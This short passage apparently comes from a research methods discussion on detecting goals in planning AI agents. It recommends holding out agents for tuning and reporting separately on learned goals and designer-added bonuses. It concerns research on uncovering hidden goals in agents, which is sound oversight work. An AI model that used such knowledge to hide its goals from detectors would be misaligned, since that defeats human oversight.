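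Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools. A planner study should likewise choose its features, thresholds and number of simulated steps using agents excluded from the final test. It should also report results separately for goals that arose in training and bonuses that the designers added directly, because a method that detects only the added bonuses could fail on a real agent.
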